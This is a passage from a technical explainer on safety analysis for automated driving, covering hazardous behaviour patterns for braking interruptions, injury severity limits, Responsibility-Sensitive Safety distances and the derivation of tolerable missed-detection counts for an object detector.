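Engineers can also link the model to a safety case. An annex to ISO 21448 lays out such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The foggy scenario can serve as evidence that the engineers analysed a known hazard, and the changed design as evidence that they dealt with it. If someone later replaces the lidar, the engineers can trace which claims they need to re-examine.

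Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety concept that specifies measures against malfunctions, but ISO 21448 doesn't describe an equivalent for the behaviour of the vehicle. *Toward a Model-Based Approach for Behavioral Safety Concepts in Automated Driving* proposes a SysML model that connects each functional insufficiency in the specified behaviour to a safety measure, and demonstrates it in one scenario. *Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (Erz, 2026) combines system models with simulation so that engineers can evaluate the safety argument repeatedly as the design develops. Its case study is a Level 4 highway pilot.

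The links are qualitative. A link from fog to the detector means that an engineer expects fog to impair detection, but it doesn't quantify how many more vehicles the detector will miss. The model also has no links for causes that nobody thought of.

### Measuring what leads to a missed detection

In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, written with the car-parts maker Bosch, Adee (2023) estimates these missing numbers from data. The thesis mainly uses a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving the probabilities of each effect for every combination of its causes.

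Experts drew the first version of the network to show what can cause a neural network to miss cars in lidar data. Weather affects the road surface and the light, which in turn affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (one object hiding another) and truncation (part of an object lying outside the sensor's field of view) can each lead to a missed detection. Adee estimated the probabilities using data from a test car with four lidars on its roof, which drove mostly on European highways. He divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and estimated a separate set of probabilities for each cell.

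The resulting maps show how often the detector misses a car at each position. It missed fewer cars nearby than far away, and largely hidden cars much more often than fully visible ones. Rain made only a slight difference, possibly because the data contained only light rain. There was too little data on truncation to draw a conclusion.

Adee also searched for triggering conditions that the experts had left out. The method compares new scenes with the network's probabilities and flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of its records are as improbable as the rarest 5 per cent in the training data. Experts then looked at the flagged scenes and suggested explanations, including dense traffic, cars loaded on a trailer, and labelling mistakes. The number of flagged scenes fell when they added traffic density to the network as a cause of missed detections, and also when they added it as a cause of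 occlusion, so they kept both links.

A common cause of this kind can distort the estimated effect of occlusion. Take invented figures in which the detector misses 40 per cent of hidden cars in dense traffic and 20 per cent in light traffic. Dense traffic makes up half of all driving, but 90 per cent of hidden cars are in dense traffic. Simply counting misses among hidden cars gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 per cent, part of which is due to the traffic. To isolate the effect of occlusion, engineers weight each traffic level *t* by how common it is overall:

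*P*(miss | do(hidden)) = Σ *P*(miss | hidden, *t*) × *P*(*t*)

Here "do" means that the cars are hidden by intervention, regardless of traffic. This gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 per cent. The correction works only if the network contains all the common causes, which Adee acknowledges is hard to show.

Other suggestions were less successful. Adding whether the detected car was parked, stopped or moving increased the number of flagged scenes by 29 per cent, which counted against it. Distinguishing urban roads from highways reduced the number by 4 per cent, but only 863 records came from urban roads, compared with almost 200,000 from highways, and the experts asked for more data. Data are also scarce for rare conditions such as tunnel lighting, which may be especially important for safety.

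The maps also leave out time. They give the probability that the detector misses a car in a single labelled record, so they don't show whether misses are scattered or come in a long run. The network ends at the missed detection, so engineers can't use it to determine whether the automated car would still brake.

### Conditions that affect harm and conditions that affect sensing

The methods described so far collect different kinds of scenario conditions. Snow on a kerb helps cause the hazardous behaviour, while a person at the bus stop makes it dangerous. A condition can influence whether the hazardous behaviour leads to harm, and it can change what the system receives as input through its sensors, maps or radio messages. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions by these two properties and call a condition "input-relevant" if it changes the input. For a car with a camera and the hazardous behaviour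 "no braking", this gives four classes.

| | Changes the input | Doesn't change the input |
|---|---|---|
| **Influences harm** | A stopped vehicle ahead | Road friction |
| **Doesn't influence harm** | The colour of that vehicle | The radio station playing inside it |

The radio station illustrates the fourth class, for which Czarnecki and Kuwajima give no example. The stopped vehicle belongs to two categories because the car may hit it and the detector may miss it. Its colour can make it harder to detect but doesn't make the collision worse. Low friction lengthens the stopping distance without changing the camera image. The sorting depends on the car's equipment, so friction would become input-relevant too if a sensor measured it.

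A triggering condition must change the detector's input to cause an error, but many conditions that change the input don't cause errors. For example, a stopped car's grey paint affects every image of the car, but may have nothing to do with a particular failure to detect it.

The classes determine what engineers have to include in each model. For the Clause 6 model, which is used to assess harm, they have to include the driving policy, the stopped vehicle and the road friction. Colour is irrelevant because this model has no detector, and the engineers switch the braking off directly. For the Clause 7 model, which is used to find causes, they have to include colour as well, but they leave the radio station out of both models.

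This keeps the first model small. Ten speeds and five levels of friction give engineers 50 cases to examine. Adding twelve colours and six kinds of lighting would raise that to 3,600.

To use the Clause 6 model, though, engineers have to decide how long to switch the braking off, and neither guide words nor STPA provides that duration. The word "no" produces the same table entry whether the braking is off for a tenth of a second or seven seconds. "Less" is just as vague. In the example from *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a car that brakes at a constant 0.98 metres per second squared instead of 1 stops 2.7 metres behind the other vehicle instead of 5, which is harmless, but at a constant 0.9 it hits the vehicle. STPA does have guide words for time, but "too late" and "too short" assume a limit that the engineers still have to work out.

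## Hazardous behaviour patterns: how much deviation is too much

Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate how long the braking can be off without the car hitting the stopped vehicle. They build a small mathematical model of the approach, switch the braking off in it for different lengths of time, and work out which interruptions end in a crash. They express the result as a hazardous behaviour pattern, which specifies how large a deviation from the vehicle's intended behaviour must be, how long it must last and when it must occur to be hazardous in a given scenario.

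A pattern is a set of instances of a hazardous behaviour that share a property. For the behaviour "braking interruption", an approach in which the car doesn't brake between 2.6 and 4.5 seconds is one instance, and a harmless one. One pattern is the set of all instances with at least 19 interrupted time steps out of 150. An engineer can check whether any approach belongs to this set by counting the interrupted steps in its record.

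Since this is a Clause 6 analysis, it doesn't depend on what causes the interruption. If engineers replace the detector, the pattern stays valid as long as the driving policy, the brakes and the scenario remain the same.

### The high-level scenario model

In the model, only the car's position *s* and speed *v* change over time. The car accelerates as the driving policy commands, without delay. The stopped vehicle is 117.5 metres from the start, so the distance to it is *d* = 117.5 − *s*.

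At every moment, the policy calculates how hard the car must brake to stop 5 metres behind the vehicle:

*a*(required) = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − 5))

What the car does depends on the result, in metres per second squared:

- **Below 1:** the car doesn't brake. It accelerates at 1 until it reaches its top speed of 15 metres per second, and then holds that speed.
- **From 1 to 8:** the car brakes at exactly the required rate.
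- **Above 8:** the car brakes at 8, the hardest it can manage. It also does this if it is still moving less than 5 metres from the vehicle.

Switching between these rules so abruptly would give a jerky ride, so a real car's policy would smooth the changes. The car would still have to brake at about the required rate on average. Simulation tests with the driving software WISE-ADS supported this simplification.

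Engineers first run the model without interruption to check the intended behaviour. The car stops where it should, and the required rate stays at 1 because the square of the speed shrinks in proportion to the distance left to the stopping point.

The engineers then add a switch between the policy and the car. In each 0.1-second time step, the switch either passes on the policy's command or replaces it with an interruption. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, or holds 15 metres per second if it is already going that fast. The policy drives this way on a clear road, so the car would also behave this way if its software stopped detecting the other vehicle.

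Finally, a crash check records whether the distance to the vehicle reaches zero and how fast the car is moving at that moment.

### The shortest interruption that ends in contact

Suppose the car has been braking normally at 1 metre per second squared and has slowed to a speed *v*. It needs *v*²/2 metres to reach its stopping point, so the vehicle is *v*²/2 + 5 metres away. Now the braking stops for a time τ. The car accelerates to *u* = *v* + τ and covers (*u*² − *v*²)/2 metres while doing so. It then brakes at 8 and needs another *u*²/16 metres to stop. The car just touches the vehicle if these two distances add up to the distance it had at the start of the interruption:

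*v*²/2 + 5 = (*u*² − *v*²)/2 + *u*²/16

Collecting the terms gives *u*² = 16(*v*² + 5)/9, and therefore

τ = (4/3) × √(*v*² + 5) − *v*

The necessary duration depends on when the interruption begins. If it begins when the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the vehicle is still 55 metres away, and the braking must be off for 3.66 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle is only 5.5 metres away, but the car is moving so slowly that the braking must still be off for 2.27 seconds. The worst moment, when the shortest interruption is enough, lies between these speeds. Setting the derivative of τ to zero gives *v*² = 45/7, a speed of about 2.5 metres per second, with the vehicle 8.2 metres away. The duration is then √35/3, or 1.97 seconds, which matches the figure Czarnecki and Kuwajima report.

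This interruption begins about 12.5 seconds into the approach, when the car has nearly finished braking and is moving at little more than jogging pace. The car speeds up to 4.5 metres per second, then brakes as hard as it can and stops against the other vehicle.

The acceleration adds considerably to the danger. If the car held its speed instead, the shortest dangerous interruption would last 2.96 seconds. A policy that waits briefly before speeding up on an apparently clear road would therefore tolerate longer interruptions.

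The same calculation also shows which other conditions matter. With a standstill gap *G* and a hardest braking rate *B*, and with gentle braking and acceleration still at 1, the shortest dangerous interruption lasts

τ = √(*G* × (*B* − 1) / (*B* + 1))

On a slippery road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the shortest interruption that ends in contact falls from 1.97 to 1.73 seconds. Reducing the gap from 5 metres to 2 has a larger effect, lowering it to 1.25 seconds. The top speed doesn't appear in the formula because the worst interruption comes when the car is already slow. A faster car has a longer approach and can crash harder, but the shortest interruption that ends in contact stays the same.

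Real cars also take time to react. Czarnecki and Kuwajima account for this by adding the delay to the interruption. With a half-second delay, an interruption of 1.47 seconds would be enough to cause contact.

### From impact speed to injury

A manufacturer will accept touching a bumper at walking pace more often than hitting it at 50 km/h, because the harm is likely to be less severe. ISO 26262 divides harm into four severity classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 means light to moderate injuries, S2 means severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that people may not survive.

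Czarnecki and Kuwajima assign impact speeds to these classes using a statistical model of real crashes. The limits apply to belted front-seat occupants of the moving car. A crash at up to 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h) counts as S0, one at up to 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) as S1, one at up to 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) as S2, and anything faster as S3. A separate injury model gives a 10 per cent risk of serious injury at about 30 km/h. This roughly agrees with the limits, since S2 corresponds to a risk above 10 per cent and begins at 28 km/h.

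The crash statistics use the change in the car's speed during the collision, which the analysis assumes equals the impact speed. That is nearly true if the car hits a heavy lorry. If it hits a car of the same weight, both cars move off together and its speed changes by only about half as much. Even an impact at 15 metres per second would then change its speed by about 7.5 metres per second, which falls in S1 instead of S3. The classification is therefore very cautious for collisions between cars, but it doesn't cover the people in the vehicle that the car hits, whose injuries also count as harm under ISO 21448.

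Each limit also has a shortest interruption. For impacts below about 5.2 metres per second, the car is already braking again when it hits the vehicle. For faster impacts, the shortest interruption lasts right up to the crash, so the car hits the vehicle while still accelerating. The braking term then drops out of the equation. With *u* now the impact speed,

*v*² = *u*²/2 − 5 and τ = *u* − *v*

At an impact speed of 6 metres per second, *v*² is 13, so the interruption begins at 3.61 metres per second and lasts 2.39 seconds. The formula also reproduces the published figures of 2.29 seconds for 5.3 metres per second and 2.76 seconds for 7.8.

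For 10.3, the calculation gives a *v*² of 48.0, so *v* is 6.93 and the interruption lasts 3.37 seconds, but the paper prints 3.57. The paper's later step counts also use 3.57, so a misprinted digit alone does not explain the difference.

| Severity | Impact speed (m/s) | Shortest interruption | Interrupted steps at which this severity becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 s | 19 |
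| S1 | above 5.3 | 2.29 s | 23 |
| S2 | above 7.8 | 2.76 s | 28 |
| S3 | above 10.3 | 3.37 s (printed: 3.57 s) | 34 (printed: 36) |

The error makes the result less safe. An interruption of 35 steps, or 3.5 seconds, can end in an impact at 10.8 metres per second, which is above the S3 limit, but the paper says an S3 crash requires at least 36 interrupted steps. When the paper applies the analysis to the detector, it lowers the limit to 35 missed detections, which is still too high. The limits for the other classes are unaffected.

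### One long interruption or several short ones

The calculation so far assumes a single interruption, but the braking can also fail, return and fail again. Each of the 150 steps can be interrupted or not, which gives 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences (more than 10⁴⁵), too many to simulate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this problem with a theorem that any series of interruptions can be replaced by a single one with the same total duration and a faster impact. They state the theorem without printing a proof.

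Their example has two interruptions. The first begins after 2.6 seconds, when the car is moving at 12.4 metres per second, and lasts 1.9 seconds. It raises the required braking rate from 1 to 2, which the car can easily manage. The second begins after 6.6 seconds and lasts 2.1 seconds. The car then can't stop even at maximum braking, and it hits the vehicle at 6 metres per second. The two interruptions last 4 seconds in total, whereas a single interruption of 2.39 seconds could cause the same impact.

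The theorem is plausible for this model, because an early interruption, when the car is moving faster, must last longer to have the same effect. To double the required rate from 1 to 2, an interruption's length in seconds must be about 0.155 times the car's speed in metres per second. That is 1.9 seconds at 12.4 metres per second, but only 0.6 seconds at 4. Engineers can therefore replace the early interruption in the example with a shorter one directly before the later one. It would begin at about 8.8 metres per second and last 1.35 seconds. The car would then be in the same place at the same speed when the later interruption began, and the crash would be the same, but the total interruption time would fall from 4 seconds to 3.45. If there are more than two interruptions, engineers can repeat the step until only one is left.

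A different argument applies if the car is braking at its maximum between two interruptions. If the later interruption is moved earlier, the car accelerates first and brakes afterwards, so it spends more of the time at high speed, covers more ground and hits the vehicle harder. Together these arguments only sketch a proof, and they depend on this particular policy. Engineers would have to check the claim again for a policy that became more cautious after each interruption or took a while to resume braking.

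### Nineteen steps out of 150

If one continuous interruption is always the worst, its shortest dangerous duration limits the total for all sequences. No sequence with a total interruption shorter than 1.97 seconds can end in contact, however its steps are arranged. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define their patterns only by the number of interrupted steps. If ρ is the set of interrupted steps in an approach and |ρ| is their number, a pattern contains every sequence for which

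*k*(min) ≤ |ρ| ≤ *k*(max)

The undisturbed approach takes the longest, at 15 seconds or 150 steps, because any interruption makes the car arrive sooner. The upper limit *k*(max) is therefore 150. The lower limit is 19 steps, rounded down from 1.97 seconds. The pattern for all crashes caused by braking interruptions is then "19 or more interrupted steps out of 150".

Nineteen steps last only 1.9 seconds, so in this model even the worst 19-step sequence stops just short of contact. A limit of 20 would have been enough. The rounding is inconsistent, because the limits for the higher severity classes are rounded down and then increased by one, but here it errs on the safe side.

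The pattern also contains many harmless sequences. In one, the braking is off for the first 68 steps of the approach, so the car travels 102 metres at full speed, then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 1.4 metres behind the vehicle. In another, twenty single-step interruptions are spread over the whole approach. The pattern is therefore an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every hazardous sequence and some harmless ones.

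This kind of error is acceptable in a safety argument because every crash from a braking interruption in this scenario requires a sequence from the pattern. If engineers show that the pattern occurs in at most one approach in a million, then at most one approach in a million can end in such a crash. That conclusion wouldn't follow if the pattern left out some hazardous sequences. The error in the S3 limit therefore matters, because the printed pattern leaves out the S3 crashes that are possible with 34 or 35 steps.

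An over-approximation can reject a safe system. Suppose the car often fails to brake during the first few seconds of an approach, because its detector works poorly at long range, but never fails to brake close to the vehicle ahead. It may regularly exceed 19 interrupted steps and still never crash. Engineers could define a narrower pattern that also accounts for when the interruptions occur, but this condition would be more complicated to check, and they would have to carry it back through the rest of the software.

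Patterns for higher severity contain fewer sequences. An approach with 40 interrupted steps belongs to the patterns for S3, S2 or worse, S1 or worse and any crash. An approach with 25 belongs only to the patterns for S1 or worse and any crash. An approach in the S3 pattern can lead to an S3 crash but does not necessarily do so, since the interrupted steps may all have come at the start, where they are harmless. Engineers can set a separate limit on how often each pattern may occur, with the strictest limit for S3. They derive these limits from the acceptance criteria and from how often the car approaches a stopped vehicle.

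### Braking too weakly

A pattern can also limit the size of a deviation instead of its duration. Czarnecki and Kuwajima model insufficient braking by multiplying the required rate by 1 − η, where η is the relative shortfall. The shortfall may vary over the approach, up to a maximum set by the pattern. To find the worst outcome, they keep η at that maximum throughout.

With a shortfall of 14 per cent, the policy underestimates the braking it needs and starts to brake about 16 metres late. But it keeps recalculating the required rate as the car approaches the other vehicle. Braking too little leaves the car slightly too fast, which raises the next calculated rate, so the car brakes progressively harder. Czarnecki and Kuwajima found that the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even with a shortfall of 50 per cent, it overshoots by less than 2 metres and stops well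 short of the other vehicle.

A car that held a constant rate instead would hit the vehicle even with a 10 per cent shortfall, as in the earlier example. A 14 per cent shortfall can therefore be harmless or cause a crash, depending on whether the policy can correct it.

The model also yields the shortfall at which the car first touches the vehicle. Let *r* be the distance left to the stopping point. While the car brakes at (1 − η) × *v*²/(2*r*), its braking rate grows in proportion to *r* to the power −η. The car starts to brake when this rate reaches 1, at *r* = 112.5 × (1 − η), and continues until the rate reaches its maximum of 8. From there it brakes at a constant 8, and it ends up beyond the stopping point by

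overshoot = 112.5 × η × 8^(−1/η) metres

For a shortfall of 50 per cent, this gives an overshoot of 0.88 metres, and for 14 per cent, far less than a millimetre. Both are within the published bounds. The overshoot reaches the full 5 metres at a shortfall of about 74 per cent. This assumes that only the calculation is wrong and that the brakes can still deliver 8 m/s² when the policy commands it. If worn brakes or a wet road also limit braking, the car will tolerate a smaller shortfall.

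In the 50 per cent case, a driver close behind who expects a normal stop may still run into the car, because it brakes gently at first and at full force at the end, when it is moving at 5.3 metres per second. The model contains no vehicle behind the car, so its crash check can't detect such a collision. Engineers would have to examine this risk in a separate scenario, with unintended hard braking as the hazardous behaviour.

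### Other scenarios and other forms of pattern

Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied the same approach to six scenarios. They modelled braking interruptions when the car approaches a stationary object, when a slower vehicle merges in front of it, and when the vehicle ahead stops hard. They also modelled unintended acceleration while the car waits behind a stopped vehicle and while it follows a moving one at a steady distance. The sixth scenario was a failure to yield at a junction with stop signs.

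We can work out the case of the waiting car with the numbers already used. The car stands 5 metres behind the other vehicle and starts to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. After τ seconds it has covered τ²/2 metres and needs another τ²/16 metres to stop. These distances add up to 5 metres when τ is 2.98, so the car has about three seconds to detect the mistake and start braking.

Three forms of pattern were enough for these scenarios. The first counts all the steps with hazardous behaviour within a period, as in "19 or more out of 150". The second counts only consecutive steps, anywhere in the period. The third counts only consecutive steps at the beginning of the scenario. For the stopped vehicle, the threshold in the third form would be 69 steps, because the car can still stop after 68. This is much higher than the threshold of 19 in the first form, so the choice of form can greatly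 affect the requirement. But a pattern limited to the beginning would miss the short, late interruptions that are the most dangerous here, so it would be no use on its own for this scenario.

All six scenarios concern speeding up and slowing down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave steering errors, such as drifting out of the lane, to future research.

### Where the intended behaviour comes from

To measure a deviation, engineers need a precise description of what the car should have done. A short policy is enough for the stopped vehicle, but for merging or following in traffic, they also need to consider what other drivers might do. Several frameworks for safe driving provide rules and assumptions for these situations. The best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed in *On a Formal Model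 of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It starts from five common-sense rules, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind. To follow this rule, a car must keep a distance from which it can stop even if the driver ahead suddenly brakes hard. Suppose the rear car drives at *v* and the front car at *w*. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*. After that it brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *c*. The safe distance is then

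*d*(min) = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)

or zero if the result is negative. If the distance falls below this, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. Within the response time, it must start to brake at *b* or harder, and it must keep doing so until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead never brakes harder than *c* or reverses.

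A very high value of *c* covers almost every driver, but it makes the last term nearly vanish, so the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally under such a rule, and they want regulators to set the values. The engineering association IEEE first published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. An amendment of May 2026 adds scenarios and types of road user, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report 5 May 2026* (2026). Engineers who model a hard-stopping vehicle ahead as a hazardous behaviour pattern also have to decide how hard it can brake.

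For a stationary vehicle, *w* is zero and the last term disappears. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 8, the remaining terms add up to *v*ρ + ρ²/2 + (*v* + ρ)²/16, which is the distance the car covers during and after a braking interruption of length ρ. Engineers therefore use the same equation in RSS, to calculate the distance the car must keep for a known response time, and in the pattern analysis, to calculate how much time the car can lose at the distance set by the policy.

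Engineers may also choose a different braking rate. RSS uses a rate that the car can be relied on to achieve, and *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS distances are intentionally conservative. Because this caution is a drawback when generating critical test scenarios, *ScenePilot* replaces the RSS distance with a physical limit based on instant reactions and the hardest possible braking. The stopped-vehicle model also uses the hardest braking the car can manage, 8 metres per second squared. Engineers who doubt that the car will always achieve this should use a lower rate, which shortens the limit on interruptions.

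RSS on its own doesn't describe a comfortable stop. If a car travelling at 15 m/s has a response time of half a second, during which it may accelerate at 1 m/s², and must then brake at 4 m/s², its safe distance from a stopped vehicle is 37.7 metres. The car may continue at full speed until it reaches that distance, and must then brake four times as hard as in the intended behaviour of the example. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the framework's logic, acknowledges that proper responses may be quite harsh because RSS considers only safety, not comfort or fuel consumption.

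An extension called goal-aware RSS is closer to what the pattern analysis needs. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its rules, which each have four parts: a condition that holds at the start, a manoeuvre, a goal that holds at the end, and a safety condition that holds throughout. For the stopped vehicle, the starting condition could be that the car has at least *v*²/2 + 5 metres left. The manoeuvre is to cruise and then brake at 1 m/s², the goal is to be stopped 5 metres behind the vehicle, and the safety condition is that the car never touches it. If engineers can prove the rule, they know the intended behaviour is safe before they inject any deviation.

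Longer manoeuvres consist of several such rules. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car pulling over. In the last part of the manoeuvre, the car cruises for a calculated time and then brakes at a fixed rate until it stops at the target. Engineers work backwards from this part, making the condition under which it succeeds the goal of the part before it, and so on to the start.

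All these proofs assume that the car knows where the other vehicles are. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the car's perception misses the vehicle ahead, the car can't be sure of keeping even the first rule of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. This makes the car less likely to overlook a vehicle completely, but the safe-distance formula doesn't specify in how many frames the car may miss one.

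## Hazardous error patterns: working backwards from the vehicle to the detector

The limit of 19 interrupted steps out of 150 applies to the whole car. Because the object detector doesn't brake, the team developing it can't use this limit directly and needs one on the detector's own errors. In their Clause 7 analysis, Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive that limit by working backwards from the missing braking, through the planner and the tracker, to the detector's output.

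### What counts as an error

ISO 26262 defines an error relative to a correct value. For perception, the correct value is the ground truth, meaning what was really on the road. In the model of the stopped vehicle, the detector outputs only the distance to the vehicle ahead, or its maximum range if it finds nothing. A missed detection is therefore an output of the maximum range when the vehicle is closer. If the detector finds the vehicle, its error is the difference between the estimated and the true distance.

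Prediction and planning have no ground truth. A prediction component estimates what other road users might do next. If it predicts that a car at a junction may turn or go straight, and the car goes straight, including the turn was not an error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest that a prediction error is leaving out a likely future, such as a plausible turn. They judge a planner by the quality of its planned actions or by how far those actions deviate from a desired policy. Engineers therefore have to decide which futures are likely and which actions are desirable before they can count errors.

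For missed detections, an error sequence is the list of frames in which the detector missed the vehicle, and a hazardous error pattern could be "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". Errors usually pass through several components before they affect the car, so each of these components has its own pattern.

### Weakest preconditions

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions in the 1970s as a way to reason about whether programs are correct. The engineer states what must be true after a program has run, and works backwards line by line to find what must be true before it starts. Take a two-line program that calculates how much room a car has left if it reacts half a second late:

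```
room = distance - 5
room = room - 0.5 * speed
```

Suppose *room* must be greater than zero at the end. The last line subtracts half the speed, so before that line, *room* − 0.5 × *speed* must be greater than zero. The first line sets *room* to *distance* − 5, so *distance* must be greater than 5 + 0.5 × *speed* before the program starts. At 15 metres per second, that means more than 12.5 metres.

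A distance of more than 20 metres would also guarantee the result, but this condition is stricter than necessary, since 15 metres is enough. The weakest precondition admits every input that leads to the required result.

To analyse hazards, engineers start from the failure instead. If the failure is that *room* is zero or less, the same steps show that it occurs whenever *distance* is at most 5 + 0.5 × *speed*. Earlier researchers used weakest preconditions this way to derive fault trees from program code, but each of their faults was a single event, such as a defective line or a corrupted memory cell. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the idea to sequences by looking, for each component, for the largest set of input error sequences that produces a given hazardous pattern at the output.

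### A more detailed model of the car

The Clause 6 model contains only the car's motion and its driving policy, so it cannot represent detector errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima extend it to a detailed scenario model, which adds the sensor, the detector, the tracker and the car's measurement of its own speed. They also add road conditions that affect the sensor, here the other vehicle's appearance, the scenery and fog.

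Engineers first run the detailed model without errors. As long as the detector's range is greater than the 117.5 metres at which the approach begins, the policy receives the true distance and speed, and the car stops exactly as in the simpler model. They then add switches at the outputs of the tracker and the detector. A switch can replace the true distance with the maximum range, which means "nothing there", in any chosen time step. The engineers inject errors at one output at a time and keep the other inputs correct, so any braking interruption must come from the injected errors.

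The planner is the easiest component to analyse. If the maximum range is 150 metres and the tracker has lost the vehicle, the planner calculates the braking needed for a vehicle 150 metres away. At 15 metres per second, this is 15² / (2 × 145), or 0.78 metres per second squared. The car starts to brake only at a threshold of 1, so it holds its speed, or accelerates if it is below its top speed. The interruption switch in the Clause 6 model had the same effect.

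Each step without a track therefore causes one step without braking, so the planner does not change the pattern. "At least 19 interrupted steps out of 150" becomes "at least 19 steps without a track out of 150".

### What the tracker hides

The tracker's keep-alive rule makes the next step harder. Let *c* be the number of consecutive misses that the tracker can bridge. The wording of the rule in *STEAM & MoSAFE* differs from the formula by one frame. Under the formula, the tracker bridges *c* misses and drops the track at the next one, which agrees with how Czarnecki and Kuwajima later apply the rule to WISE-ADS. With *c* = 9, the track disappears at the tenth miss in a row and returns with the next detection.

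Under this rule, the tracker can be without a track only if the detector missed the vehicle in the latest frame, so the tracker can mask misses but can't add any. If the detector misses the vehicle from the start of the approach, however, there is no track to maintain, and all of those misses reach the planner.

Once a track exists, a run of *m* consecutive misses leaves the planner without a track for *m* − 9 steps, or for none if *m* is nine or less. The exact weakest precondition contains every sequence in which these steps, plus any misses before the first detection, total at least 19. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider this set difficult to specify and over-approximate it as "at least 19 misses in 150 frames". This is safe because 19 steps without a track require at least 19 misses. By the same reasoning, more severe crashes require at least 23 misses for S1, 28 for S2 and, with the corrected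 figure, 34 for S3.

The two sequences have the same number of misses but differ in ways the simple count does not capture. The frames are 0.1 seconds apart, and the detector finds the vehicle in every frame not listed.

| Missed frames | Misses | Steps without a track | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110–118, 120–128, 130–138 and 140–141 | 29 | 0 | The car stops normally |
| 117–145 | 29 | 20 | The car hits the vehicle at 1.5 m/s |

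In the first sequence, the detector never misses the other vehicle ten times in a row, so the tracker compensates for every miss. In the second, the tracker compensates for the misses in frames 117 to 125 and then loses the other vehicle for two seconds. The loss begins at almost exactly the worst moment, and by the time the car brakes at full force, the other vehicle is 1.1 metres away.

Both sequences belong to the pattern, so a detector team working to this limit would have to count the harmless one as a failure. In a more extreme case, a detector that found the vehicle only in every tenth frame would miss it in 135 of 150 frames, and the car in the model would still stop normally.

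For a tracker this simple, engineers could avoid the over-approximation by running recorded detections through the keep-alive rule and counting the steps without a track. But the requirement on the detector would then depend on the tracker's settings. If another team reduced *c* from nine to five, the detector team would have to evaluate its results again. The limit of 19 misses holds for any value of *c*, which is useful if different companies supply the two components.

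Engineers can also make the limit less strict without examining every run. If the car already has a track when the approach begins, 19 steps without a track require at least 28 misses, because the tracker keeps the track through the first nine misses of any run. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make this adjustment for WISE-ADS, adding nine frames to the number of misses the car can tolerate. The adjustment applies only if the detector has found the vehicle early enough, which engineers also have to check.

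### Replacing the simplifications

The derivation assumes that the car reacts without delay and measures distance and speed perfectly. All three assumptions make the limit of 19 too generous for a real car.

Engineers account for a reaction delay by adding it to the length of every interruption, as in the Clause 6 analysis. A half-second delay lowers the limit from 19 steps to 14. Engineers also start the scenario before the car needs to brake, and add any logic the software uses to predict speed and distance.

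A speed error affects how hard the car brakes. The required rate depends on the square of the speed, so if the car underestimates its speed by 10 per cent, it calculates only 81 per cent of the braking it needs. More generally, a braking shortfall η results from a relative speed underestimate of

1 − √(1 − η)

Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest setting the largest braking shortfall that counts as normal, then recalculating the limit on interruptions for a car that always brakes too weakly by that amount. In the example, with a shortfall of 10 per cent, equivalent to underestimating the speed by about 5 per cent, the shortest dangerous interruption is 1.68 seconds and the limit falls to 16 steps. Either error would be harmless on its own. The policy corrects a shortfall of this size during the approach, but the shortfall leaves less time to recover from an interruption.

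Distance errors can come from the detector or from the tracker. If the detector consistently places the vehicle 2 metres too far away, the car stops 3 metres behind it instead of 5. The tracker adds error during a gap in detection because a real Kalman filter has to extrapolate, whereas the model supplies it with the true distance. This error is small for a stationary vehicle. At 15 metres per second, a 5 per cent error in the car's measurement of its own speed puts the distance off by about 0.7 metres after nine missed frames. A moving vehicle could brake during the gap, and the tracker could not detect this.

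Other components may have more complicated rules than this tracker. Engineers can still work backwards through them, but they may have to over-approximate at several components in a row, and each over-approximation adds harmless sequences to the pattern. Czarnecki and Kuwajima want software tools to support the derivation, so that engineers can choose between a precise pattern and one that is easy to check. They leave developing these tools to future work.

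### Why the derivation stops at the neural network

The next step backwards would be to find every sequence of images for which the detector produces at least 19 misses. For the tracker, engineers could read the answer from a rule, but the network contains no such rule. They also cannot try every input, because there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018). Even if someone could calculate the set of images that cause misses, there might be no way to describe it that a person could understand.

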